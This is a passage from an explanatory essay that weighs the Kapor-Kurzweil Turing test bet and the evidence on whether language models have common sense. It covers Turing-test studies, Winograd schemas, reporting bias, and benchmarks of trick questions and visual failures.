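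A perfect imitation of a person should score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent, so the persona must have fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the actual humans did. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. That seems right, although in this experiment it partly measured what strangers expect a human to type in a chat window.

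Most judges made small talk, asking about the other party's day, opinions and feelings. GPT-4.5 handled the questions about daily life and feelings well enough to beat real people, although Kapor expected a machine to fail on them. Judges tended to decide that the other party was human if it made small typing errors, answered directly and informally, or didn't know something. Gaps in knowledge therefore made a machine more convincing in these conversations, whereas Kapor had thought they would expose it.

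Still, Kapor specified a smart judge "bent on exposing" the machine, and the judges here were students and paid volunteers with five minutes. The students did slightly better than the volunteers from Prolific, possibly because they could ask about their campus. This hints that a determined judge could do better by asking about shared local knowledge, which people seldom write down.

The longer test suggests that time alone doesn't help such judges much. LLaMa-3.1-405B was tested with a persona in both versions, and scored 56 percent whether the judges had five minutes or fifteen. Comparing GPT-5's 59 percent with GPT-4.5's 73 percent wouldn't fairly show the effect of time, because the models are different.

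Critics often object that the models needed the persona. Bergen said that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. This suggests that the models of early 2025 lacked something, since a person playing the game doesn't need to be told how to seem human. It is perhaps the best evidence in the study for Kapor's side.

### Judges who only read, and judges who ask

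Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran a far larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, describing pictures and naming the main color in an image. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges.

In most of these tests, the judge saw a single answer or read a finished conversation and could not ask questions. In the conversation task, judges labeled the human speakers human 66 percent of the time and the machines human 53 percent of the time, so they could tell the difference, but not well. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier version of the study by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, also reports that 33 AI experts spotted machine responses more often than other judges did but were no better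 at recognizing people.

The results changed when judges could ask questions. In a live test on a phone app, each judge questioned one person and one machine, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the judges identified the machine every time. They asked about age and family. The machine had an invented profile but was unconvincing about values and emotions. It also discussed technical topics in chemistry and physics more easily than an ordinary person would, and it sometimes said it was an AI program when it refused a question. The timing and length of its messages may also have given it away.

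So Kapor was at least partly right about GPT-3.5, but several of these clues had nothing to do with a lack of human experience. The researchers then ran 188 more trials using LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, and judges no longer identified it every time. Their accuracy improved as the conversation went on, up to eight exchanges. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute result, in which extra time made no difference, though their model was larger and had a carefully written persona.

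Simple classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on labeled examples beat human judges at spotting machine text, although much of the advantage came from the training. Chatbots without such training seem to be bad at it. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. A judge that calls nearly everyone human would get much the same score, so we can't infer much from it about how good the imitations were.

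### The rules of the bet

Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test and what a pass would show. Turing left most of the test's details open. Kapor and Kurzweil avoided some of this trouble by agreeing in advance on written rules, which appear in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002).

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their designees, hold two of the seats and choose the third member. The committee picks three human judges and three other people, called foils, whom the judges must not know even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. Interviews in the experiments of Jones and Bergen lasted five or fifteen minutes.

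The computer has to meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Second, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils. If two judges call all four candidates human but rank the computer as the least human, it meets the first condition and fails the second.

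Under these conditions, even a machine that judges could not tell from a human would pass a trial only about 56 percent of the time, and a real person in its place would do no better. This assumes that the judges can only guess and that each calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. Each judge then has a one-in-four chance of catching the machine, so it fools at least two of them about 84 percent of the time. But it meets the ranking condition only 9 times in 16. With judges of this kind, any machine that meets the ranking condition also meets the first one, so its chance of passing is the same as its chance of meeting the ranking condition.

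A session consists of at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. If the trials are independent, the perfect imitator succeeds in about 92 percent of three-trial sessions when one pass is enough, but only about 18 percent when it must pass all three. The committee is responsible for the detailed procedures, and Kapor and Kurzweil would presumably disagree about how many passes to require.

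Other rules help Kurzweil. All the candidates may invent their life stories, so a persona like the one Jones and Bergen used is allowed. Whoever calls the session supplies the computer and can prepare it for the game. The judges must be humans working without help from machine intelligence, which rules out a trained classifier. They don't have to be experts on AI, although Kapor's seat on the committee lets him argue for judges who know how language models go wrong.

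The two-hour length is the hardest part to assess, because none of these experiments ran nearly that long. A determined judge could return to a childhood story after ninety minutes and ask about a detail, or spend half an hour asking what it is like to learn to swim. Current models can keep a conversation of that length in memory, so contradictions would not necessarily give them away. But the judge would have more time to notice that the machine never gets bored or that its manner is slightly too even.

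### Where the bet stands

As of December 2026, the Long Now Foundation has not announced a winner of the bet. The experiments don't count toward it because none of them followed its rules. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test by the end of 2029; otherwise, Kapor wins.

Kurzweil is ahead on the evidence. In 2002 the dispute was over whether a machine could hold a conversation about human life at all, and now it is over how long one can do so with a skilled and suspicious judge. Every model that Jones and Bergen tested is more than a year old, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Those models are not necessarily better at passing as human, though. Zhang and colleagues found that this ability had little to do with scores on standard AI benchmarks.

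Forecasters mostly favored Kurzweil in 2025. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. By October 2025, 525 people had answered, and they put the probability of a pass at 85 percent. A prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60 percent that July. The market pays out for Kurzweil only if the foundation announces that he has won, and some traders may have doubted that the official test would go smoothly.

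Kurzweil can call for a session at any time before 2029 if he provides or raises the money, and a failed attempt would not lose him the bet. However, the foundation is obliged to hold only two sessions before the final one. Somebody would also have to prepare a machine to pass as human. AI companies have little reason to do this, since they generally train their models to admit to being AI, and researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, as CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) mentions.

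## How do models trained on text acquire common sense?

Language models have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, although Kapor thought a machine could not learn tacit knowledge by reading, because nobody has written it down. Lenat's staff entered everyday knowledge into Cyc by hand, whereas language models learned much of it as developers trained them to predict the next word.

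### Guessing the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (The units are really tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) A training program then compares these probabilities with the word that does come next in a real text. For a text of T words, the model's penalty, or *loss*, is

L = −[ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})] / T

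Here P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability the model gave the second word after the first, and so on. The loss is zero if the model gives every correct word a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, often many billions of them) would affect the loss. It then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and moves on to more text.

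Suppose a story contains the sentence "He left the ice cream on the dashboard, and when he came back an hour later it had melted." To use made-up numbers, a model that has learned only which words tend to follow "it had" might give "melted" a probability of 0.001. Its penalty for that word is −ln 0.001, or 6.9. A model that has also learned that "ice cream" and "melted" often occur together might give it 0.2, for a penalty of 1.6. But the second model will do badly on a story where he leaves the ice cream in the freezer, because it puts probability on "melted" that should go to other words. A third model, whose prediction depends on where the ice cream was and for how long, does well on both stories. It might give "melted" a probability of 0.6 in the dashboard story, for a penalty of 0.5, and almost zero in the freezer story.

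Neither story mentions that parked cars get hot, but a model that has learned this predicts the text better. Training reinforces any regularity that improves prediction, including facts that nobody has stated and stock phrases that have nothing to do with heat. The loss doesn't distinguish between the two, so researchers have to run experiments to find out which kind a model has learned.

### Attention and the problem of relevance

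To predict "melted", a model has to use "dashboard" and mostly ignore the color of the man's coat. Most current language models do this with a mechanism called *attention*. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, a type of network based on attention, and it soon became standard.

The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and from each list it calculates three others, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query q with the key k of each word so far. It turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1:

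weight of word j = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the sum runs over all the words so far. The network then multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results. If "dashboard", "hour" and "coat" have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and we ignore the other words, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, with many separate sets of weights in each. The numbers for "hot" therefore differ between a sentence about a peppery dish and one about a plate from the oven, even though no programmer writes a rule for telling the two apart.

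Transformers avoid two difficulties that Dreyfus described. Nobody has to label a death in the family as relevant to horse racing beforehand, because training adjusts how strongly queries and keys match. A model of a given size also does the same amount of calculation on a given prompt however much it has learned, whereas Dreyfus expected programs to search for longer as they acquired more facts.

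In other ways attention avoids the problem. It does check everything, comparing each word with all the words before it, but this is feasible because a prompt contains a limited number of words, not every fact about the world. People have also done much of the selecting already. A reporter who mentions in an article about a race that the jockey's mother died yesterday has judged that her death matters, and the network learned its weights from a huge number of such judgments. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue similarly that language models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already connected to the world.

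The distinction hardly matters for Dreyfus's own example. His handicapper had read the obituary and only needed to see what it meant for the race, and attention suits that task well. Attention helps less when nobody has mentioned the crucial fact and the model would have to ask for it.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed an alternative to the Turing test, meant to show whether a machine had common sense or only a stock of phrases. Their best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Asked what is too big, people answer that the trophy is. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes to the suitcase. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who had written an earlier pair of sentences in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence or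 because "they" advocate it.

Levesque and colleagues meant the single changed word to rule out tricks. A program that always picks the first noun, or the noun nearest the pronoun, gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. They also excluded pairs that a program could solve by association, such as one about a racecar and a school bus in which something is going "fast". They thought a large collection of English text "would likely not help much" with the remaining pairs. To do better than guessing, a program would have to work out that one thing doesn't fit inside another when the first is too big or the second is too small.

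This seemed right at first. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts that six programs entered the only contest, held in 2016, which opened with 60 pronoun questions of a similar kind. The best program got 58 percent right. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge and did no better than chance. The organizers awarded no prizes and canceled the second round, according to their web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

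Language models then improved quickly. The table gives their scores on the standard set of 273 sentences, where random guessing gets about half right. People usually score between 90 and 96 percent on sentences like these.

| Year | Language model | Practice on similar puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Custom models by Trinh and Le | No | 64% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 71% |
| 2019 (May) | BERT | Yes | 73% |
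| 2019 (November) | RoBERTa | Yes | 90% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88% |

Trinh and Le got the answer directly from next-word prediction by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn and comparing the probabilities of the words that followed. In an invented example, a model might give "big" a probability of 0.5 after "because the trophy is too" and 0.1 after "because the suitcase is too", so the method picks the trophy. For "small", the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.6, so it picks the suitcase.

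Hand-written logic did much worse because it relied on people to analyze sentences and supply the relevant background knowledge, a problem Dreyfus would have recognized. One reasoning program that Kocijan and colleagues describe solved 84 percent of the sentences when people did both jobs, but fewer than half when software did them.

*The Defeat*, two of whose five authors had helped design the test, concludes that it was easy to mark and easy for people but was not an adequate test of common sense. The mistake, it says, was to assume that because people use knowledge about sizes to work out what "it" means, a machine must do so too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence and learn nothing about understanding.

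That verdict is fair for models trained on thousands of similar puzzles, but it is harder to apply to GPT-3, which did almost as well without such training. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledged that the most detailed critique of the scores had examined only models with that training.

### Shortcuts, and harder tests

Some of the sentences were easier than their writers thought. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. To work out that "it" means the roof, a program only needs to have learned that people talk about repairing roofs more often than repairing trees. Researchers found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273. Many of the sentences had also spread across the web. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, cite counts showing that one large collection of training text contained 58 percent of the sentences, and another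 about 30 percent.

In 2019 a group led by Keisuke Sakaguchi responded with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers. An automatic filter removed sentences that simple classifiers could solve from word associations, leaving about 12,000. People got 94 percent right and the best model got 79 percent. By 2021 another model had reached 91 percent. The filter missed some poor questions, such as one that asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square when square tablecloths could not cover round tables.

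When Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande sentences so that the missing word came at the end, every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 percent. The same change lowered its score on a sample of the original Winograd sentences from 88 to 66 percent, as one would expect if many of them had been in its training text. But memorization can't explain much of the drop on WinoGrande. The researchers searched the training text of an earlier Llama model and found only 22 of the 1,267 test sentences, and the model did not do significantly better on those.

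They inferred that models depend on accidental features of the sentences. This is plausible, but the rewording also changed what they were measuring. They had originally compared the probabilities of the words after the blank, but in the new version they compared the probabilities of the two candidate words, which favors common words over rare ones whatever the sentence is about. Some of the drop may therefore come from the scoring, as the researchers partly accept.

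In 2026 WinoGrande is still used, mostly to test models that have been trained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that developers need tests they can score without giving these models instructions. *Think Twice* (2026) reports scores of about 61 to 71 percent for a range of small open models. WinoGrande can do little to distinguish between the strongest models, since GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent in 2023 and some of the questions have no good answer. Researchers who want to find questions that strong models get wrong now write trick questions, such as those in *BrainBench* (2026).

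### Green bananas

A measurable version of Kapor's doubt about books is *reporting bias*, which *The World of an Octopus* (2021) defines as people's tendency not to state the obvious. For example, writers seldom mention that grass is green. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) points out that news reports mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crash more often. A machine that took such text at face value would have a badly distorted picture of the world.

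The phrase "green banana" is much more common in Google's collection of books than "yellow banana". Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models the words "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of 11 color words. They did the same for 520 other objects and checked the results against people's judgments. Choosing the color that most often precedes the object's name in books gave the right answer for 44 percent of the objects that have one typical color. The best small models from earlier work did no better, and one of them ranked green first for bananas.

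Larger models did far better. Given five worked examples, the smallest version of GPT-3 got 20 percent of these objects right, the next two 32 and 54 percent, and the largest 82 percent. The largest version of Google's PaLM got 81 percent. The researchers examined ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake, which was labeling picnic baskets red. As the models grew, their answers agreed more with people's, while their agreement with the phrase counts leveled off or fell.

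Models could learn a banana's usual color despite this bias because the word next to "banana" is only a small part of the evidence. People also write that the bananas are still green, that a recipe needs them ripe, or that somebody painted a kitchen banana yellow. Together, such sentences give a model that predicts them well some evidence that yellow is normal. Liu and colleagues also suggest two less impressive explanations. Large models may remember longer passages that state the color, or they may have learned that writers seldom use "most" with an unusual color. Even so, Kapor's argument fails here, because a large enough collection of text can reveal obvious facts that few sentences state.

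*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that models only partly overcome this bias, and that models trained on images as well as text do better on visual facts. It draws a parallel with blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals.

### Colors and compass points

A model could correctly answer "yellow" to a question about color and still have learned only a list of separate facts. Several experiments have therefore tested whether models also represent how colors relate to each other, for example that orange lies between red and yellow.

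Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, started with 330 color samples that 51 Americans had named. They placed the 18 most common names in a color space where distance corresponds to how different two colors look. Then they took the numbers by which BERT and two other text-only models represented the same words, and calculated how similar each pair was. (BERT learned by filling in missing words, not by predicting the next one.)

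BERT's color similarities modestly matched those of human vision, with a rank correlation of at most 0.24 when the color words appeared in matched sentences. This means that, given two pairs such as red–orange and red–blue, BERT and human vision agree on which pair is closer roughly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors. However, fastText, a much simpler method of representing words, scored 0.23. So ordinary patterns of word use contain part of the structure of color, and a machine can find it without vision or a particularly complex network.

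In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) controlled more strictly for memorized phrases. They gave GPT-3 twenty examples, each a small grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by a word for the position of the 1, such as "northeast". GPT-3 then had to name the position in a new grid. In a harder version, the examples left out some directions, so the model might see north and east but have to name south.

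The web has many grids and tables of color codes, so GPT-3's training data could have included the right answers. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the test in rotated worlds, where, for example, every "north" pointed east. A person told that east is "north" can infer that west is "south" without remembering where north really is. In a third set of worlds, Patel and Pavlick assigned the words at random, which left no structure from which to infer the answers.

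| Task for GPT-3 | True world | Rotated | Random | Guessing among the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, examples of all | 43% | 46% | 18% | 13% |
| Compass directions, some left out | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Left, right, up and so on, some left out | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Colors, some left out | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one. A look-up table of memorized pairs would not produce that result, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues about the color test. The scores are still low, and the marking was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The four smaller models, all versions of GPT-2, mostly did no better on directions than guessing among the terms. This suggests that the ability depends on scale, as with the bananas. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes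 a similar trend for geography. Researchers could estimate the coordinates of cities from the numbers inside text-trained models, and the estimates were more accurate with larger models.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning arises largely from how concepts relate to one another. These experiments detected such relations.

A model can have the directions in the right arrangement and still handle space poorly. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), GPT-4o passed 2 percent of the rotation tasks in English and 27 percent in its best of the eight languages tested. How the models phrased their answers may have affected some of the results. One small model scored 100 percent on a related task in Arabic and Thai but almost zero in the other six languages, a gap that is unlikely to reflect its grasp of rotation.

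### What images, feedback and practice added

Current models learn from much more than text, so their successes don't show what a model can learn from text alone. Older results are better evidence of that, because GPT-2, the original GPT-3 and PaLM had trained only on text when researchers gave them these tests, though the examples in a prompt helped them somewhat. They had learned a good deal about sizes, colors and directions, but unevenly and only at large scale.

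Training on a particular kind of task can make up for a model's smaller size. RoBERTa, which is hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, slightly beat it on the Winograd sentences after training on similar ones in WinoGrande. But a high score after such training is little evidence of general common sense.

Images help models most with things that writers say little about, such as colors, but they may add less to a model's basic concepts than one would expect. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, 2022) connected a vision model to a language model trained only on text. The researchers left the language model unchanged and trained only a single linear projection, which converts the vision model's output into a form that the language model can take as input. The language model then performed competitively on tasks involving pictures, so the concepts it had learned from text were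 probably already arranged somewhat like the visible world.

Developers use human feedback to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers train the model to give answers that this network rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Some tens of thousands of comparisons can't have taught the smaller model enough to make up for that difference in size, so feedback seems mainly to have taught it to apply what it had already learned from text. Still, people who reject a silly answer are supplying some common sense directly, and Dreyfus would have said that this part of the model's intelligence belongs to them.

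Since about 2024, developers have also trained models on many problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and programming. A model makes many attempts, and training reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. Dreyfus found this kind of learning the most promising, and his reservation about it still largely holds. Nobody has written a program that reliably checks whether a remark at a funeral was tactless, so for questions like that developers still depend on what people have written and on what they say they prefer.

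## Where does the common sense of these models fail?

Leading language models now answer most everyday questions correctly, but researchers and hobbyists looking for gaps in their common sense have found quite a few questions that models get wrong and ordinary people find easy. Such a failure supports the claim that a body is necessary only if the lack of a body caused it, and there is often a better explanation. People may get the question wrong too, or its wording may be misleading. If the next models get it right, still without bodies, then the lack of a body can't have caused the failure.

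### Fifty meters to the car wash

Early in 2026 people began asking chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

The software company Opper made 53 models choose between walking and driving to a car wash. The tester, felix089, reported in *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* that 42 said to walk. Of the 11 that correctly said to drive, only five did so consistently over ten attempts. GPT-5 was right in seven of its ten attempts and GPT-5.2 in none.

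In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 gave the wrong answer, which was to walk. A typical explanation, from GPT-5.4 Mini, was that starting the car, maneuvering and parking would usually take longer than walking. Another model's answer, quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, was to drive only if the person was already in the car and couldn't safely walk. Such advice would be sensible for a trip that didn't require the car, such as one to a bakery.

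A model trained on text is likely to answer "walk" unless it connects the car with the car wash. People often write about whether to walk or drive, and the choice usually depends on the distance, the weather or how much there is to carry. A distance of 50 meters nearly always goes with walking. Writers hardly ever mention that customers take their cars to the car wash, because readers already know it.

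The models had the relevant fact. One user found that GPT-5.2 recommended driving once the question mentioned that the car was at home. The failure resembles Dreyfus's horse race example, in which the program has the right fact stored but doesn't use it. Dreyfus would probably have said that people see the answer by imagining themselves arriving on foot with nothing to wash.

People may solve the problem that way, but many get it wrong. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also put the choice to 10,000 people through a polling platform, and 71.5 percent said to drive. They did better than 48 of the models and about as well as GPT-5. Some respondents probably clicked without reading, but the wording also makes the mistake easier, because it presents walking as a serious option and doesn't say where the car is. The five models that were consistently right had no bodies, like the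 other 48.

Later successes on this question are weaker evidence of common sense because the question became famous. When Opper put it to six models in another session with the same title, all six answers were to drive, but one cited web pages about the car wash test.

### Two hundred trick questions

SimpleBench is a better measure of progress than any single question. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations. Its makers keep most of the questions private so that models can't learn the answers.

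In one of the few public questions, Beth puts four whole ice cubes in a frying pan in the first minute, five in the second, some more in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five a minute while the pan is frying an egg. How many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute? The answer is none, because a pan hot enough to fry an egg would melt them. A model that only does the arithmetic answers 20, since five a minute for four minutes makes 20 and all of them were added by the end of the third minute.

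Text can teach everything this question requires, since people often write about ice melting. The question is difficult because it looks like a school exercise about averages, in which it wouldn't matter that the objects are ice cubes.

Each SimpleBench question has six options, so guessing gets about 17 percent right, and a model's score is its average over five runs (Epoch AI, *SimpleBench*). All but the last of the scores in the table come from the benchmark's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, and its November 2025 leaderboard. The last comes from *SimpleBench* (2026), a copy of the September 2026 leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit, which could not recheck it.

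| Year | Who answered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 17.8% |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 61.6% |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| – | Nine people | 83.7% |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

GPT-4o did barely better than guessing. Its smaller version scored 10.7 percent, worse than guessing, presumably because the wrong options are tempting. Two years later, the best models had caught up with people.

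The comparison with people is rough. Each of the nine people answered 25 questions, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points even before allowing for differences between people, so a lead of three points is weak evidence. The models are also instructed to choose "the most realistic answer", which is a fairly strong hint that the arithmetic may not matter, though the same hint helped GPT-4o little. Trick questions in text were the best evidence in 2024 that models lacked everyday common sense, but by 2026 they no longer distinguished the best models from people.

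### Old problems with a detail changed

A model may also get a question wrong because the question resembles a well-known one. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, his injured son goes to hospital, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024 and 2025, people gave chatbots a version that identified the surgeon as the boy's father, and several models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

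Training on next-word prediction encourages this error. The riddle appears all over the web with the same answer, and versions with the crucial detail changed are rare, so a model that predicts "mother" after anything resembling the riddle will nearly always be right during training.

Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested something similar in 2024 with school arithmetic. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185, perhaps because almost every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. Irrelevant remarks like this lowered the scores of every model in the study, by up to 65 percent.

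People do this too. In France around 1980, researchers told primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most children worked out an age from the numbers. Adults make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say two, even though they know it was Noah's ark.

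A body would hardly help with any of these questions. Noticing that the surgeon is the father only requires reading the sentence. These failures are better evidence for Hofstadter's suspicion about the Winograd sentences, that a program can answer correctly by a method that has little to do with understanding the question, than for the embodiment objection.

Newer models generally solve each of these puzzles once it is well known, but models keep making the same kind of error on new puzzles. They subtracted the small kiwis in 2024, told Collins and Thorne's survivors to give up the goat in 2025, and told people to walk to the car wash in 2026. The weakness has lasted through several generations of models, although each new example takes more searching to find.

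*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most systematic recent search for common-sense failures. It contains 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four, each consisting of one original question and three close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of the questions right on a single attempt. They averaged 85.8 percent when a family counted only if a model answered all four versions correctly on repeated attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, while one of the weaker models scored 18.6 percent.

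The top five models each got at least some answers right in every family. Lacking a body is therefore a weak explanation for their mistakes, because they also lack one on the attempts they get right. At most, it could make mistakes more likely.

The exam doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will run into such mistakes, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd.

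### Smells, tastes and kicks

The failures that best fit the embodiment argument appear in a study of word meanings. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' and people's ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings were of qualities such as how pleasant or familiar a thing is. Others were about the senses, such as how strongly people experience it by smell or touch, or about movement, such as how much it involves the hands or feet.

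According to the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work, models agreed with people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features and least on motor ones. This also held when the researchers compared words on several features at once. Pasta and roses may get similar ratings for smell, for example, but pasta is much closer to noodles in appearance and taste.

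*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes language models as a powerful tool for separating what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses and movements. The two are always mixed in people, since even someone born blind has touched and smelled things and moved around.

GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, were significantly closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. Training on images probably explains some of the difference. But GPT-4 was also newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

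Models may not need a body to close the rest of the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study in which models improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. This suggests that the models fell short partly because they had seen little relevant text. Someone who writes that a girl kicked a ball doesn't add that she used her foot, just as writers seldom mention that bananas are yellow.

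The four models are also old now. Larger models come closer to people when prompted directly for such ratings, but they still use sensory and bodily features differently from people when they produce words freely.

It is also unclear how much these ratings have to do with common sense. A model could underestimate how strongly people connect ladders with their feet and still warn someone not to climb one in wet sandals. The study found a difference between models and people that closely tracks how much a concept involves the body, but to support the claim that embodiment is necessary, someone would still have to show that this difference leads to bad answers.

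### Counting coffee mugs

Mistakes about pictures have lasted longest. In 2024 researchers at Auburn University and the University of Alberta found that the leading models often could not tell from simple line drawings whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. In Google DeepMind's exam of November 2026, models had to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count how many of those in front had no steam rising from them. They also had to name the color of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Several companies' models failed these questions.

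Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of all wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam to visual perception. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 percent of the wrong answers, and miscounting objects for 23 percent. The exam leans toward pictures, but only 58 percent of the questions (316 of 544) include them. Just 16 questions test common sense about the physical world, such as what gravity does or whether a hidden object still exists.

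Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because a model typically converts a picture into lists of numbers before it starts to reason. If the conversion loses a detail, such as which of two mugs is steaming, more reasoning can't recover it.

The wording of these questions doesn't explain the models' errors, as it partly did with the car wash. People miscount things too, especially when tired or in a hurry, and a fair comparison would also require them to be right every time. But the models still make errors they made two years ago, despite rapid progress in other areas.

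In a 2025 study by researchers at Meta, language models that accept video did little better than chance at telling which of two short clips contained something impossible, such as an object that disappears while it is behind a screen. The researchers also tested V-JEPA, a network that had learned only by predicting missing parts of videos. They measured how far each clip departed from V-JEPA's predictions, and on one standard set this measure identified the impossible clip 98 percent of the time.

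So a machine can learn from watching alone that hidden objects continue to exist, which counts against the view that learning this requires a body. But these systems had not learned enough from watching to handle more complicated scenes. When Meta released a harder set of clips later that year, the best models of the time scored close to chance, while people were almost always right.

If a body matters for these tasks, it is probably because it allows a second look. Someone counting mugs looks from one to the next, leans over to see behind the big one and checks again if unsure. Brooks made much the same point when he wrote that the world is its own best model. Kelly and colleagues tested models without external tools, so their results don't show how well a model would do if it could enlarge part of the picture and look again. If that removed most of the errors, the models would have lacked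 a way to direct their attention, which software can provide without a body. If the errors remained, the problem would be how the models learned to see, and practice at moving around and handling things would be a more plausible remedy.

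## Have machines acquired the intuition of experts?

The Dreyfus brothers thought that rule-following programs would lack expert intuition as well as common sense. A chess master often sees a good move before working out why it is good, and an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers used a theory of how people acquire skills to predict that programs built from experts' rules would at best become competent.

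### Five stages on the road

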